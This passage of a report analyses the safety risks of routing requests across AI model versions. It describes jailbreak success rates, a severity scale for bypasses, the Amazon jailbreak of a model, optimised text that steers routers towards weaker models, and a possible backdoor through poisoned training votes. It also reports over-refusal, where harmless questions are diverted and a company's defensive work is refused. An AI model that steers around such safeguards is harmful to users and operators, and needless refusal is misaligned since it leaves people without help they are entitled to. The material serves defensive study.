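Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on the voting rule. If two of the five judges' votes had been enough, Opus 4.8 would have come out slightly worse than Fable 5.1. But Fable 5 did best under every voting rule, and the success rate of a simple attack, a single persuasive rewording, rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The newer attacker is unlikely to explain all of that increase.

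Fable 5's low attack success rate came partly from its leaving many attempts unanswered. It answered only 56.1% of them, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When Franco counted only answered attempts, attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded about equally often on both, at 9.74% and 10.13%. Leaving requests unanswered protects against someone who has only Fable 5, but a person with access to several models can send the same request to another one.

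### The odds for a user who can try every version

Suppose Fernhill, the invented company with the study assistant, runs a matched test on its five model versions. The harm rates are 2% for Large 3, 3% for Large 2, 5% for Voice 1, 12% for Small 3 and 40% for the fine-tuned copy in the staff tool. Fernhill's average harm rate, weighted by the traffic each version receives, might be close to 2%, but somebody who wants a harmful answer can try all five versions.

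If the versions fail independently, the chance that all of them handle a harmful request safely is

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.60 = 0.477

The chance that at least one version fails is therefore 52.3%. If Fernhill's engineers cut Large 3's harm rate from 2% to 0.2%, that chance falls only to 51.4%. Removing the fine-tuned copy lowers it to 20.5%. If the staff need that copy, reducing its harm rate to 12% would lower the chance to 30.1%, which is still far more useful than any improvement to Large 3.

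Fernhill can get the same benefit for most of its users by controlling access. Students cannot log in to the staff tool, so their figure is already 20.5%. The calculation for each group of users should include only the routes that group can reach, and anyone with a stolen staff password belongs in the riskier group.

Versions rarely fail independently, because some requests are harder to refuse than others. At one extreme, every request that gets past a stronger version also gets past all the weaker ones, so an attacker gains nothing by trying the stronger versions. At the other extreme, no two versions fail on the same request, so the attacker's overall success rate is the sum of the versions' failure rates.

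| | Failures fully overlap | Failures are independent | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five versions** | 40% | 52.3% | 62% |
| **Best version improved to 0.2%** | 40% | 51.4% | 60.2% |
| **Worst version removed** | 12% | 20.5% | 22% |

The total risk depends on the overlap, but removing the worst version helps far more than improving the best one in every column, so it remains the priority.

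How much real versions overlap seems to depend on how closely related their training was. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and compared how often each prompt worked. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' jailbreak success rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 between copies of one base model that had separate rounds of the same safety training, 0.811 between models from separate training runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models trained on different data.

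A copy made from the same base model may therefore help an attacker little more than another try at the original would, as long as the copy's refusals are intact. A separately trained model is more likely to have weaknesses of its own. The models tested had only about a billion weights, though, and the pattern may differ in large commercial ones. The three Anthropic models in Franco's study had different weak points. Attacks seeking help with software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation and Fable 5 on misinformation.

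A company that kept the result for each request can measure how much its versions' failures overlap. It can count the requests that at least one version answered harmfully, then leave out one version at a time and count again. The version whose removal lowers the count most should be fixed first. That will usually be the version with the highest harm rate, but a moderately weak version that fails on requests the others handle safely can matter more than a weaker one whose failures all occur in other versions too.

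### What a harmful answer is worth to an attacker

So far we have counted all harmful answers equally, which exaggerates the danger of weak models. A model may agree to help with a cyberattack and then produce code that does not work. In Pal's test, 31.1% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's replies to wrapped requests were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, compared with 1.4% for the largest. The smallest model's high harm rate is a reason to distrust it, but many of its answers would be useless to a competent criminal.

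Anthropic has drafted a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for judging how much a bypass matters in cybersecurity. Reviewers score each finding on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the output is unreliable and only an expert could pick out the good parts.
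- *Breadth* is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little work and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

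The sum of the scores determines one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. Reviewers may raise the level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the finding becomes worse in combination with another, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how easy or widely known the technique is.

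The stopping rule is especially important for downgrades. Selecting an older model from a menu takes no skill or secret knowledge, so a downgrade would often score near the maximum for ease and discoverability. Whether the downgrade matters then depends mostly on what the older model can do for an attacker.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a different set of axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it holds up through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. Content already available elsewhere counts as less severe, but no single axis decides the overall assessment. CNAS also wants the US government to test each reported jailbreak against models across the industry, which would show whether the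 bypass gave an attacker anything new.

### The Amazon report on Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 was largely about capability gain. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon took its report to administration officials on 11 June, two days after the model's release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

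On 12 June the government placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Hall attributes the suspension to a viral jailbreak by another researcher, but Axios and Anthropic trace it to the Amazon report.

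Anthropic then tested other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller and older model. If that is right, the reported output gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere, so the capability gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0.

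This view has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome. Its post lists the models that reproduced the findings but not the number of tries or false leads for each. A model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth after dozens of false leads, so testing the models under matched conditions would have made the argument stronger.

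The government was worried about more than the vulnerabilities in the report. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, the bypass was alarming because Mythos might do much more harm if the same technique worked on harder tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities and had reached only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

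To settle that disagreement, testers would have to try the technique on tasks that Fable 5's underlying model can do and weaker models cannot. A list of reproduced findings is not enough. If the technique fails on all of these tasks, Anthropic's low rating is justified, but if it works on even a few, the original report understated the problem.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it wrongly blocks more harmless requests in everyday coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. The classifier therefore protects against more dangerous uses of the technique, but it probably does little to stop an attacker from finding the reported vulnerabilities. If those vulnerabilities had been dangerous in themselves, Anthropic would have needed to strengthen the protections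 on Opus 4.8 as well.

### When a weaker model is dangerous enough

Capability gain is relative to existing tools, which keep improving. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, made public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

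That is sensible for a flaw that most organisations have had years to repair. It is less reassuring when the baseline rises because other AI models have become better at attacking. A bypass's rating can then fall to CJS-0 even as more help becomes available to criminals. Each developer could also truthfully say that its own weak routes add nothing to what the others' models already offer, so none would have a reason to fix its routes first.

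The baseline can also include a company's own older models. Anthropic cites Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 to show that a bypass of Fable 5 is minor. That argument is valid for Fable 5, but it doesn't settle whether the older models should give the answer. A company reviewing downgrades could score the finding again without its own models in the baseline. If the capability gain is zero only when they are included, the older models need attention. In the Amazon case, the second score would probably still be zero, since GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities.

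Old models can also be capable enough for real misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, before Fable 5 existed, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The bans show that people were trying to use earlier models for prohibited cyber activity, but they don't prove that the models made attacks more successful. Cybersecurity is also the field in which Opus 4.8's refusals were much weaker than those of both Fable models in Franco's tests, and Opus 4.8 has considerable skill in it.

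In other fields, such as fraud and harassment, a model's capability hardly limits the harm it can do. A small model can write a convincing scam message or abuse, and Grok's image tools needed no advanced reasoning to produce sexualised pictures of real people. The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, and a company that applied its stopping rule to harassment or fraud would dismiss many routes that can do real damage. The harm rate is a better guide in those fields, and a version that complies with harmful requests 40% of the time is a serious problem even if it is weak at mathematics.

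Finally, testing one version at a time can underestimate what a user with several versions can do. Research on combining models shows that limited contributions from separate models can add up to something none of them would provide alone. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise a finding's level when it links with others to create a greater risk, but it is unclear whether they can still do so after a capability gain of zero has ended the scoring. They should be able to for downgrades, because each step of such a combination might score zero by itself.

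## Keep users from steering the router

Testing every model version measures each one's harm rate, but not how often the router sends harmful requests to the least safe version. That depends on how the router scores requests and how far users can shift those scores.

### What the router's score measures

Companies use cost routers because strong models cost far more than weak ones, while on easy questions their answers are about equally good. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give a formula for the saving. If a request to the strong model costs ρ times as much as one to the weak model, and the router sends a share φ of requests to the strong model, routing divides the bill by

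ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ)

compared with using the strong model for everything. At a price ratio of 25, sending 5% of requests to the strong model divides the bill by 11.4, and sending 10% divides it by only 7.4. Operators therefore have good reason to leave nearly all traffic with the weak model.

The router sends a request to the weak model when *P*, its estimate of the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, falls below the operator's threshold. Everything then depends on what counts as better. RouteLLM, a widely studied family of research routers, learned this from 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and from 120,000 synthetic examples. One router in the family uses a method called matrix factorisation. It represents each model and each request as a list of numbers, combines them into a quality score δ, and computes

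*P* = σ( δ(strong model, request) − δ(weak model, request) )

where σ squeezes the difference into a value between 0 and 1. Another router looks up the votes on similar past requests. A third uses BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to predict the vote directly, and a fourth uses a Llama model to predict how good the weak model's answer would be.

All four predict which answer people would prefer, and for a harmful request that may be the unsafe one. Someone who asks for help with a crime and receives one refusal and one full answer will probably vote for the full answer. If strong models refuse more often, a router trained on such votes would learn a low *P* for harmful requests and send them to the weak model. This is a plausible explanation for the routing results below, though those studies did not test it directly.

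Newer models show the same mismatch between usefulness and safety. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 open models on usefulness and on security, which included refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness but ninth for security, while Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B came first for security but ninth for usefulness. The researchers also tested eight configurations of existing routers on security requests from unfamiliar sources, and six did about as well as random choice or worse.

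An operator who monitors only average quality won't notice the problem. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a weak model that answers 99% of requests correctly. The other 1% are all patients' questions about one kind of drug interaction, and it gets every one wrong. A router could send every request to that model and still meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality. Harmful requests usually make up much less than 1% of traffic, so a router could mishandle all of them and barely change the average.

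### Harmful requests reach weak models without manipulation

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2026), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, tested three RouteLLM routers with 50 harmful requests, in plain words and in two disguised forms. The routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Mistral-7B. When nobody tried to influence the routing, the matrix-factorisation router sent 4% of the harmful requests to GPT-4o, the BERT router sent 8%, and the Llama-based router sent 48%, which is close to chance.

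They also tested two commercial routers on Amazon's Bedrock platform. The one that chooses between two Anthropic models sent 10% of harmful requests to the stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The one that chooses between two of Meta's Llama models sent 69.3% to the larger model, so it was the only one of the five routers that did clearly better than chance.

The research routers seemed to choose a model by subject more than by difficulty. They sent nearly all simple programming and arithmetic exercises to GPT-4o, including ones the weak model could answer equally well. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or programming keywords to requests on other subjects, an average of 98% switched to the strong model. The routers also seem to have treated harmful requests as a category, usually sending them to the weak model. Of 48 harmful requests sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled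 examples in the routers' training data. Kassem and colleagues warn that this could be a back door, since anyone able to add votes to the training data might teach a router where to send a certain kind of request.

GPT-4o refused every plainly worded harmful request, while Mistral-7B complied with all of them. The router sent 98% of these requests to Mistral-7B, so a user who typed one into the combined system would nearly always have succeeded.

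The share of requests sent to the weak model doesn't measure harm by itself. Amazon's Anthropic router sent 90% of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku, which is a serious problem only if Haiku refuses them much less reliably than Sonnet does.

### How much manipulation adds

Suppose a share *w* of harmful requests goes to a weak model with harm rate *h*ᵂ, and the rest go to a strong model with harm rate *h*ˢ. The harm rate of the whole system is the weighted average

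*H* = *w* · *h*ᵂ + (1 − *w*) · *h*ˢ

The RerouteGuard study provides a way to check this. Zhang and colleagues sent their 250 harmful prompts through all four RouteLLM routers, with GPT-4o (harm rate 10.4%) as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B (76%) as the weak one. They set each router's threshold so that about half of the prompts went to each model. The formula then predicts a system harm rate of

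0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 10.4% = 43.2%

Next they optimised text to change the routing and added it to the prompts. The table shows the results when the attacker could see the router's scores. The last column applies the formula to the weak model's share under manipulation.

| Router | Weak model's share, before → after | Measured harm rate, before → after | Predicted harm rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|
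| **Matrix factorisation** | 50.0% → 96.2% | 42.8% → 73.4% | 73.5% |
| **Similar past requests** | 50.4% → 72.6% | 45.2% → 58.9% | 58.0% |
| **BERT** | 50.0% → 61.4% | 45.2% → 52.4% | 50.7% |
| **Llama-based** | 50.0% → 47.8% | 40.4% → 39.5% | 41.8% |

The formula assumes that the router chooses a model independently of which requests each model would answer harmfully. This cannot be exactly true, but the formula's predictions were within four percentage points of the measured rate in all of the study's safety tests.

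The attack shifted far fewer requests to the weak model on three of the routers than on the worst one, and the Llama-based router sent slightly more requests to the strong model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that added text tends to make a request look more complex, which pushes it towards the strong model. This would also explain why they found it easier to raise an operator's costs by getting simple questions sent to the strong model. But an attacker with no access to the Llama-based router, using ordinary readable text, still raised its weak-model share to 67.0% and its harm rate to 50.8%.

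Ordinary routing raised the harm rate slightly more than the worst manipulation did. GPT-4o alone had a harm rate of 10.4%. Putting the matrix-factorisation router in front of it raised that to 42.8% without any attack, and the worst manipulation added another 30.6 percentage points.

The even split was also chosen for the experiment. In Kassem and colleagues' test, the same type of router at its default threshold sent 96% of harmful requests to the weak model with no manipulation. At that share, the formula gives a harm rate of 73.4% for GPT-4o and Mixtral, the same as under the worst attack, so an attacker has little to gain from steering such a router.

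GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Mixtral from 2023, so the gap between them is historical. A company should use the harm rates from its own matched tests in the formula, along with the share of harmful test requests that its router sends to each model. It should measure that share separately, because its router can split ordinary traffic very differently.

### What happened with GPT-5's router

According to SecurityWeek, Adversa AI reported in August 2025 that users could steer GPT-5's router towards older models such as GPT-4o. However, OpenAI's description of the router includes no older models, and the document containing that description mentions GPT-4o only as the predecessor of the fast model, gpt-5-main.

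Both accounts could be partly right, because gpt-5-main resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-4o. When OpenAI added known jailbreaks to prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, GPT-4o to 6.3% and gpt-5-thinking to 0.5%. For prompts about violence, the rates were 5.2%, 4.5% and 0.1%. A reply from gpt-5-main could therefore easily have looked like one from an older model, so Adversa's researchers may have misidentified the model but still found a real weakness.

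These rates are far lower than Mixtral's, but the ratio between the two GPT-5 models is large. If each model received half of such crime prompts, the harm rate under the formula would be about 3.6%, seven times that of gpt-5-thinking alone.

The router is designed to consider users' stated wishes, so users could also influence its choice of model by asking. That is harmless when a user asks for more careful thought and gets the reasoning model. Requests for a quicker answer need more caution because granting them can weaken the safeguards. One option is to grant such requests only after a safety check has cleared the conversation.

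### Defences that work whether or not anyone steers

A service could remove the weakness by sending every request to its strongest model. But Adversa estimated that routing might save OpenAI up to $1.86 billion a year, and many users like fast replies, so most companies will keep the router and protect the system around it.

Suppose Fernhill puts a router in front of Large 3 and Small 3, which have harm rates of 2% and 12%. Without manipulation, the router sends 90% of harmful requests to Small 3. The table shows the system's harm rate under different defences. In the second column, an attacker steers as many harmful requests as possible to Small 3, and in the third, the attacker also bypasses the defence. The strength of each defence is invented for illustration.

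| Defence | No steering | Steering | Steering, and the defence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 11% | 12% | – |
| **Filter that stops 90% of harmful requests** | 1.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| **Small 3 improved to a 4% harm rate** | 3.8% | 4% | 4% |
| **Topic rule that sends 75% of harmful requests to Large 3** | 4.3% | 4.5% | 12% |
| **Detector that sends all steered requests to Large 3** | 11% | 2% | 12% |

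**Filters around the router.** A filter placed before the router checks every request, including those that a filter on the strong model would miss because they go to another model. It has to be a text classifier, since an activation probe can't work before a model has run. The open-source vLLM Semantic Router works this way. vLLM (2026) lists jailbreak filtering among the features of its first major release in January 2026, and vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak Protection* describes small BERT classifiers that block malicious requests before any model receives them.

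The filter should read the whole conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a study of routing in longer conversations, reports that existing single-turn routers treat each query in isolation. A short follow-up asking for more detail looks easy by itself, so such a router may send it to the weak model even if the earlier messages were clearly about something dangerous.

Filtering everything costs money, which offsets some of the savings that routing is meant to provide. *MultiTurnRoute* describes a cheaper approach called SafeRoute, which checks most inputs with a small safety model and calls a large one only for hard cases. But SafeRoute is also a router, so an attacker might be able to make a hard case look easy. Anyone who adopts this design should also test whether users can steer it.

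A second filter should check the answer. Text that a user adds to mislead the router may also mislead the first filter, but the second can evaluate the answer without seeing that text. Dangerous instructions are equally dangerous whichever model wrote them, so the same output filter can check answers from every model in the pool.

The operator can set **a minimum standard for every model** by admitting a model to the router's pool only if its harm rate is at or below a set maximum. Unlike the other defences, this limits *H* however users steer the router, because *H* is a weighted average of the two models' rates and can't exceed the higher one. If every model in the pool has a harm rate of at most 4%, steering can't push the system above 4% on the same kinds of request. The standard must also apply to models that the router rarely picks, such as a mini version that takes over at a usage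 limit.

Adversa's co-founder, Alex Polyakov, recommended putting a filter before the router or making all the models safe, and ideally doing both. In Fernhill's case, the filter and the improved Small 3 would together reduce the harm rate to about 0.4%, and the rate would rise only to 4% if the filter failed completely.

Research on routers built for safety also favours choosing safe models over relying on routing. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that on unfamiliar categories of request, these routers gained little over a single good model chosen in advance. The standard for choosing models should limit false refusals as well as harm, because the least harmful of the 44 models in the study refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

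Elbakoury and colleagues note that operators often use a fixed rule to send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model, even when the wording looks simple. They advise writing this rule as a direct restriction on routing, because a router given only a quality target for the topic could still choose a cheaper model that appears to meet it.

The rule costs little if it covers only narrow topics. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, raising its share of traffic from 5% to 6% means routing cuts the bill by a factor of 10.2 instead of 11.4. A broad rule, such as one covering every health question, could use up much of the saving.

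A topic rule works only if the system can detect the topic. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect security requests for their own router. It caught 99.6% of those from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from new ones. It also wrongly flagged about 13% of ordinary requests from new sources. An attacker will look for wording that the classifier misses, so the outcome in the third column of Fernhill's table is a realistic possibility for this defence.

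Rules are harder to evade when they use facts the user cannot write into a prompt, such as the account type, the surface or the tools the application has switched on. vLLM's June 2026 version can use identity as a routing signal alongside the output of safety classifiers. It also warns operators about unknown fields in the configuration file. Without this warning, a misspelt setting could disable a safety rule unnoticed.

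### Detecting manipulated requests

RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, looks for signs of steering rather than for harmful content. It checks each new request before the router receives it:

1. It pairs the request with four ordinary requests from its training data.
2. A small language model turns both requests in each pair into lists of numbers, and a classifier compares the lists to decide whether the requests are of the same kind.
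3. If at least three of the four comparisons find a difference, the detector blocks the request. A two–two tie lets it through.

Comparing requests in pairs matters because ordinary requests vary widely. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that classified each request alone. It did well on open-ended questions but wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary prompts in two sets of exam-style and mathematics questions. The version that used pairs identified nearly all manipulated requests, with an average false positive rate below 2.5% across four benchmarks. It took 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the four routers.

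Other defences did badly in the same tests. A filter for strange-looking text missed every attack written in readable sentences. Letting four routers vote had almost no effect, because text that fooled one usually fooled the others. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, did no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence about its usefulness because the underlying questions contained nothing harmful for it to find.

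Zhang and colleagues tested the RerouteGuard detector on simple, harmless questions that an attacker had pushed towards the strong model to waste money. The main weakness in their evidence is that they did not test it on the 250 harmful prompts pushed towards the weak model. The steering text may look similar in both cases, but a company that wants protection against downgrades should test the detector on harmful prompts before relying on it.

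The detector still stopped every attempt when the attacker knew the router's scores and used the detector's output to refine the text, but 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded when the attacker had full access to the system's internals. Attackers rarely have that much access to a commercial service, but they are more likely to have it if the service uses published routers and detectors unchanged.

Even a perfect steering detector would leave Fernhill with a harm rate of 11%, because harmful requests also reach Small 3 through ordinary routing, which the detector would not flag. An attacker who learned of the detector could stop steering. Detection is useful mainly for a router that already sends most harmful requests to the strong model but could be steered into sending them to a weaker one.

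### What to do when the detector raises an alarm

Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack. In a million requests there are 100 attacks and 999,900 ordinary requests. With a false positive rate of 2.5%, the detector raises about 24,998 false alarms. Even if it catches all 100 attacks, the share of alarms that are false is

24,998 / (24,998 + 100) = 99.6%

The false positive rate could be higher in practice, because RerouteGuard wrongly flagged about 4% of complex but ordinary questions. At that rate, more than 99.7% of alarms would be false. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for even half of the alarms to be genuine.

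A service that banned users after one alarm would therefore ban people over about 250 innocent requests for each attack. Blocking the request, as RerouteGuard does by default, is milder but still leaves thousands of people without an answer. Sending the flagged request to the best-protected model is better. Honest users get a good answer, perhaps a little more slowly, and attackers don't reach the weak model they wanted.

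This response is affordable. If the strong model normally receives 5% of traffic and the detector diverts 2.5% of the rest to it, its share rises to about 7.4%. If the strong model costs 25 times as much as the weak one, routing then cuts the bill by a factor of 9.0 instead of 11.4, compared with sending all traffic to the strong model.

However, someone who wants to run up the operator's costs can easily reach the expensive model by deliberately setting off the alarm. The only loss is money, and spending limits for each account can contain it.

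Several alarms from one account are stronger evidence of an attack than a single alarm, but weaker than they appear, because false alarms aren't spread evenly among users. Someone whose normal work resembles an attack may trigger the detector every day, so a person should review the requests before the company acts against the account.

### Why a statistical guarantee fails against an attacker

Operators might prefer a router with a proven limit on its errors. Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, presented one at a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their router first estimates, from the text of a request, the probability that the cheap model will suffice. They then take a separate set of requests with known results, called the calibration set, and find the lowest score threshold at which they can be confident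 that the failure rate is acceptable. Formally, the guarantee is

Pr( failure rate among requests sent to the cheap model > α ) ≤ δ

where the operator chooses the tolerated failure rate α and the risk δ of exceeding it.

In a test on general-knowledge questions, with α at 20% and δ at 10%, the router sent 90.3% of requests to Mixtral instead of GPT-4, failed on 19.1% of those, and saved 87% of the cost. On school mathematics, with α at 30%, it sent only 36.7% to Mixtral and failed on 28.0% of those. A conventionally tuned router sent more requests to Mixtral but failed on 31.7%, which broke the 30% limit.

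"Safety" in the title means correctness. A failure is a request that the cheap model gets wrong and the expensive one would have gotten right, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether answers are harmful. It also limits only the average failure rate across all requests sent to the cheap model. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that some groups of requests may fail more often than α, and harmful requests could be one such group.

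A company could adapt the method by redefining failure as a harmful answer that the strong model would not have given, and by calibrating the router on harmful requests. At one fixed threshold, testing only about 230 harmful requests and finding no failures would give 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%.

The harder problem is that the guarantee requires *exchangeability*. Roughly, if someone shuffled the calibration requests together with the live ones, no one should be able to tell which were which. Ordinary traffic may come close to meeting this condition until users' interests change. An attacker deliberately violates it by trying different wordings and keeping those that get a high score from the router and a harmful answer from the cheap model. The calibration set contains few or no requests like these, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate theirs.

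Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps against people who reuse them, but against new techniques the operator still has to rely on the filters and on how well the weakest model in the pool refuses.

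## Decide where flagged requests should go

When a filter flags a request, the service can refuse it or pass it to another model. OpenAI and Anthropic have deliberately sent risky requests about hacking or biology to a less capable model, usually an older one. OpenAI has also moved emotional conversations from an older model to a newer one that it expected to behave better.

### Less capable models for dangerous skills

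OpenAI took the first approach in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Models had progressed from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or days, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and the skills that help defenders can also help attackers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help stealing credentials, and uses classifiers to detect suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less skilled at hacking.

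These checks initially applied to whole accounts. Developers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by joining a programme for verified users. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. An account-level check is harder to escape by rewording a request, but it can move a developer's unrelated work to the weaker model.

Anthropic built a similar hand-off into Claude Fable 5 in June, sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner, and it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 was much better for users than a refusal. More than 95% of early sessions involved no hand-off. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the question went to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down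 public model we’ve ever seen*. Users would find a filter that broad hard to tolerate if it led to a refusal each time.

Suppose a filter flags 1,000 requests, of which 10 come from attackers. The older model answers 20% of the attackers' requests harmfully and gives useful help to 90% of the honest users. Passing all 1,000 requests to it produces 2 harmful answers and 891 useful ones, while refusing them all produces neither. But refusing may not prevent the 2 harmful answers, because attackers can send the same requests directly to the older model if users can select it from a menu, as they can with Opus 4.8.

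According to this argument, the older model's lighter filters are acceptable, even though it may agree to more harmful requests, because it is less capable and its help is therefore worth less to an attacker. There is good evidence for this capability gap in hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without some of its safeguards, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8.

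The Amazon case and Franco's tests showed that Axios overstated the limits of Opus 4.8 when it reported that the model lacks the reasoning ability for the high-risk requests. Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 keeps the most advanced help away from attackers, but they can still get some help from the older model.

The older model may also be more useful to an attacker after a hand-off than alone. Anthropic reruns the flagged request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation, so the older model can build on what Fable 5 has already written. In a long project, an attacker might get the plan and most of the code from the stronger model before one step triggers the filter. A company that uses this design should test the older model with the stronger model's work already in the conversation.

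### Stricter models for sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing "safety routing" in ChatGPT. When a conversation became sensitive or emotional, the system could switch from the user's model to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care. The switch was temporary, and the system decided separately for each message. After strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

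In this case the danger is the older model's behaviour. A reply that misses signs of a crisis or encourages a harmful plan can do great damage even if the model is poor at mathematics and programming. Routing the conversation to a weaker model would not reduce that damage and might increase it.

Training can change this kind of behaviour quickly. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update cut the replies that fell short of its standards for people in distress by 65–80%. That figure compares two versions of GPT-5 released less than two months apart, so it doesn't show how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o. The routing test had also begun before the update.

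The newest model is not always the strictest. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service. Developers who call these models with their own system prompt don't get that fix, so a service that forwarded distressed users to Fable 5 because it was the latest release could have left them less protected.

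Choosing a model separately for each message is risky here for the same reason as in cost routing. In OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, usually no single message reveals what the user intends. The service should therefore keep using the stricter model for some time after the last sign of distress.

### Choosing between refusal, an older model and a stricter model

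Both directions can be right, because expected harm depends on two quantities:

expected harm = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is the model's harm rate for that kind of request, and *s* is the damage that a typical harmful answer does. An older model often has a higher *h* and a lower *s* than a newer one. Sending it a request is safer than letting the newer model answer only if

*s*(new) / *s*(old) > *h*(old) / *h*(new)

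If the older model answers 20% of flagged requests harmfully and the newer one 0.5%, handing them to the older model is justified only if the newer model's harmful answers are more than 40 times as damaging. That is plausible for a model that can discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. But in a conversation about suicide, a bad reply from either model does roughly the same damage, so the model with the lower harm rate should answer.

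Refusing a flagged request removes the risk from that request, but it also has drawbacks. A person in crisis who receives only a refusal gets no help. Professionals may take their work elsewhere. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, respond to a cyberattack, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. The refusals slowed down a defender, and Anthropic could neither filter nor monitor the work that followed.

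The table applies this reasoning to common types of harm.

| Type of harm | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced hacking help that defenders also need** | Older model | Its help adds much less to what attackers can already do |
| **Openly criminal hacking, such as stealing credentials** | Refuse | Honest users lose almost nothing |
| **Professional biology that could also aid a weapons project** | Older model | It can answer simpler questions but is worse at long research projects |
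| **Direct help with biological or chemical weapons** | Refuse | Even limited help could contribute to a catastrophe |
| **Copying a model's private reasoning to train a rival** | Refuse | Honest users can still ask for an ordinary explanation |
| **Suicidal thoughts or severe distress** | Stricter model | The user needs a careful answer, and a refusal could do harm |
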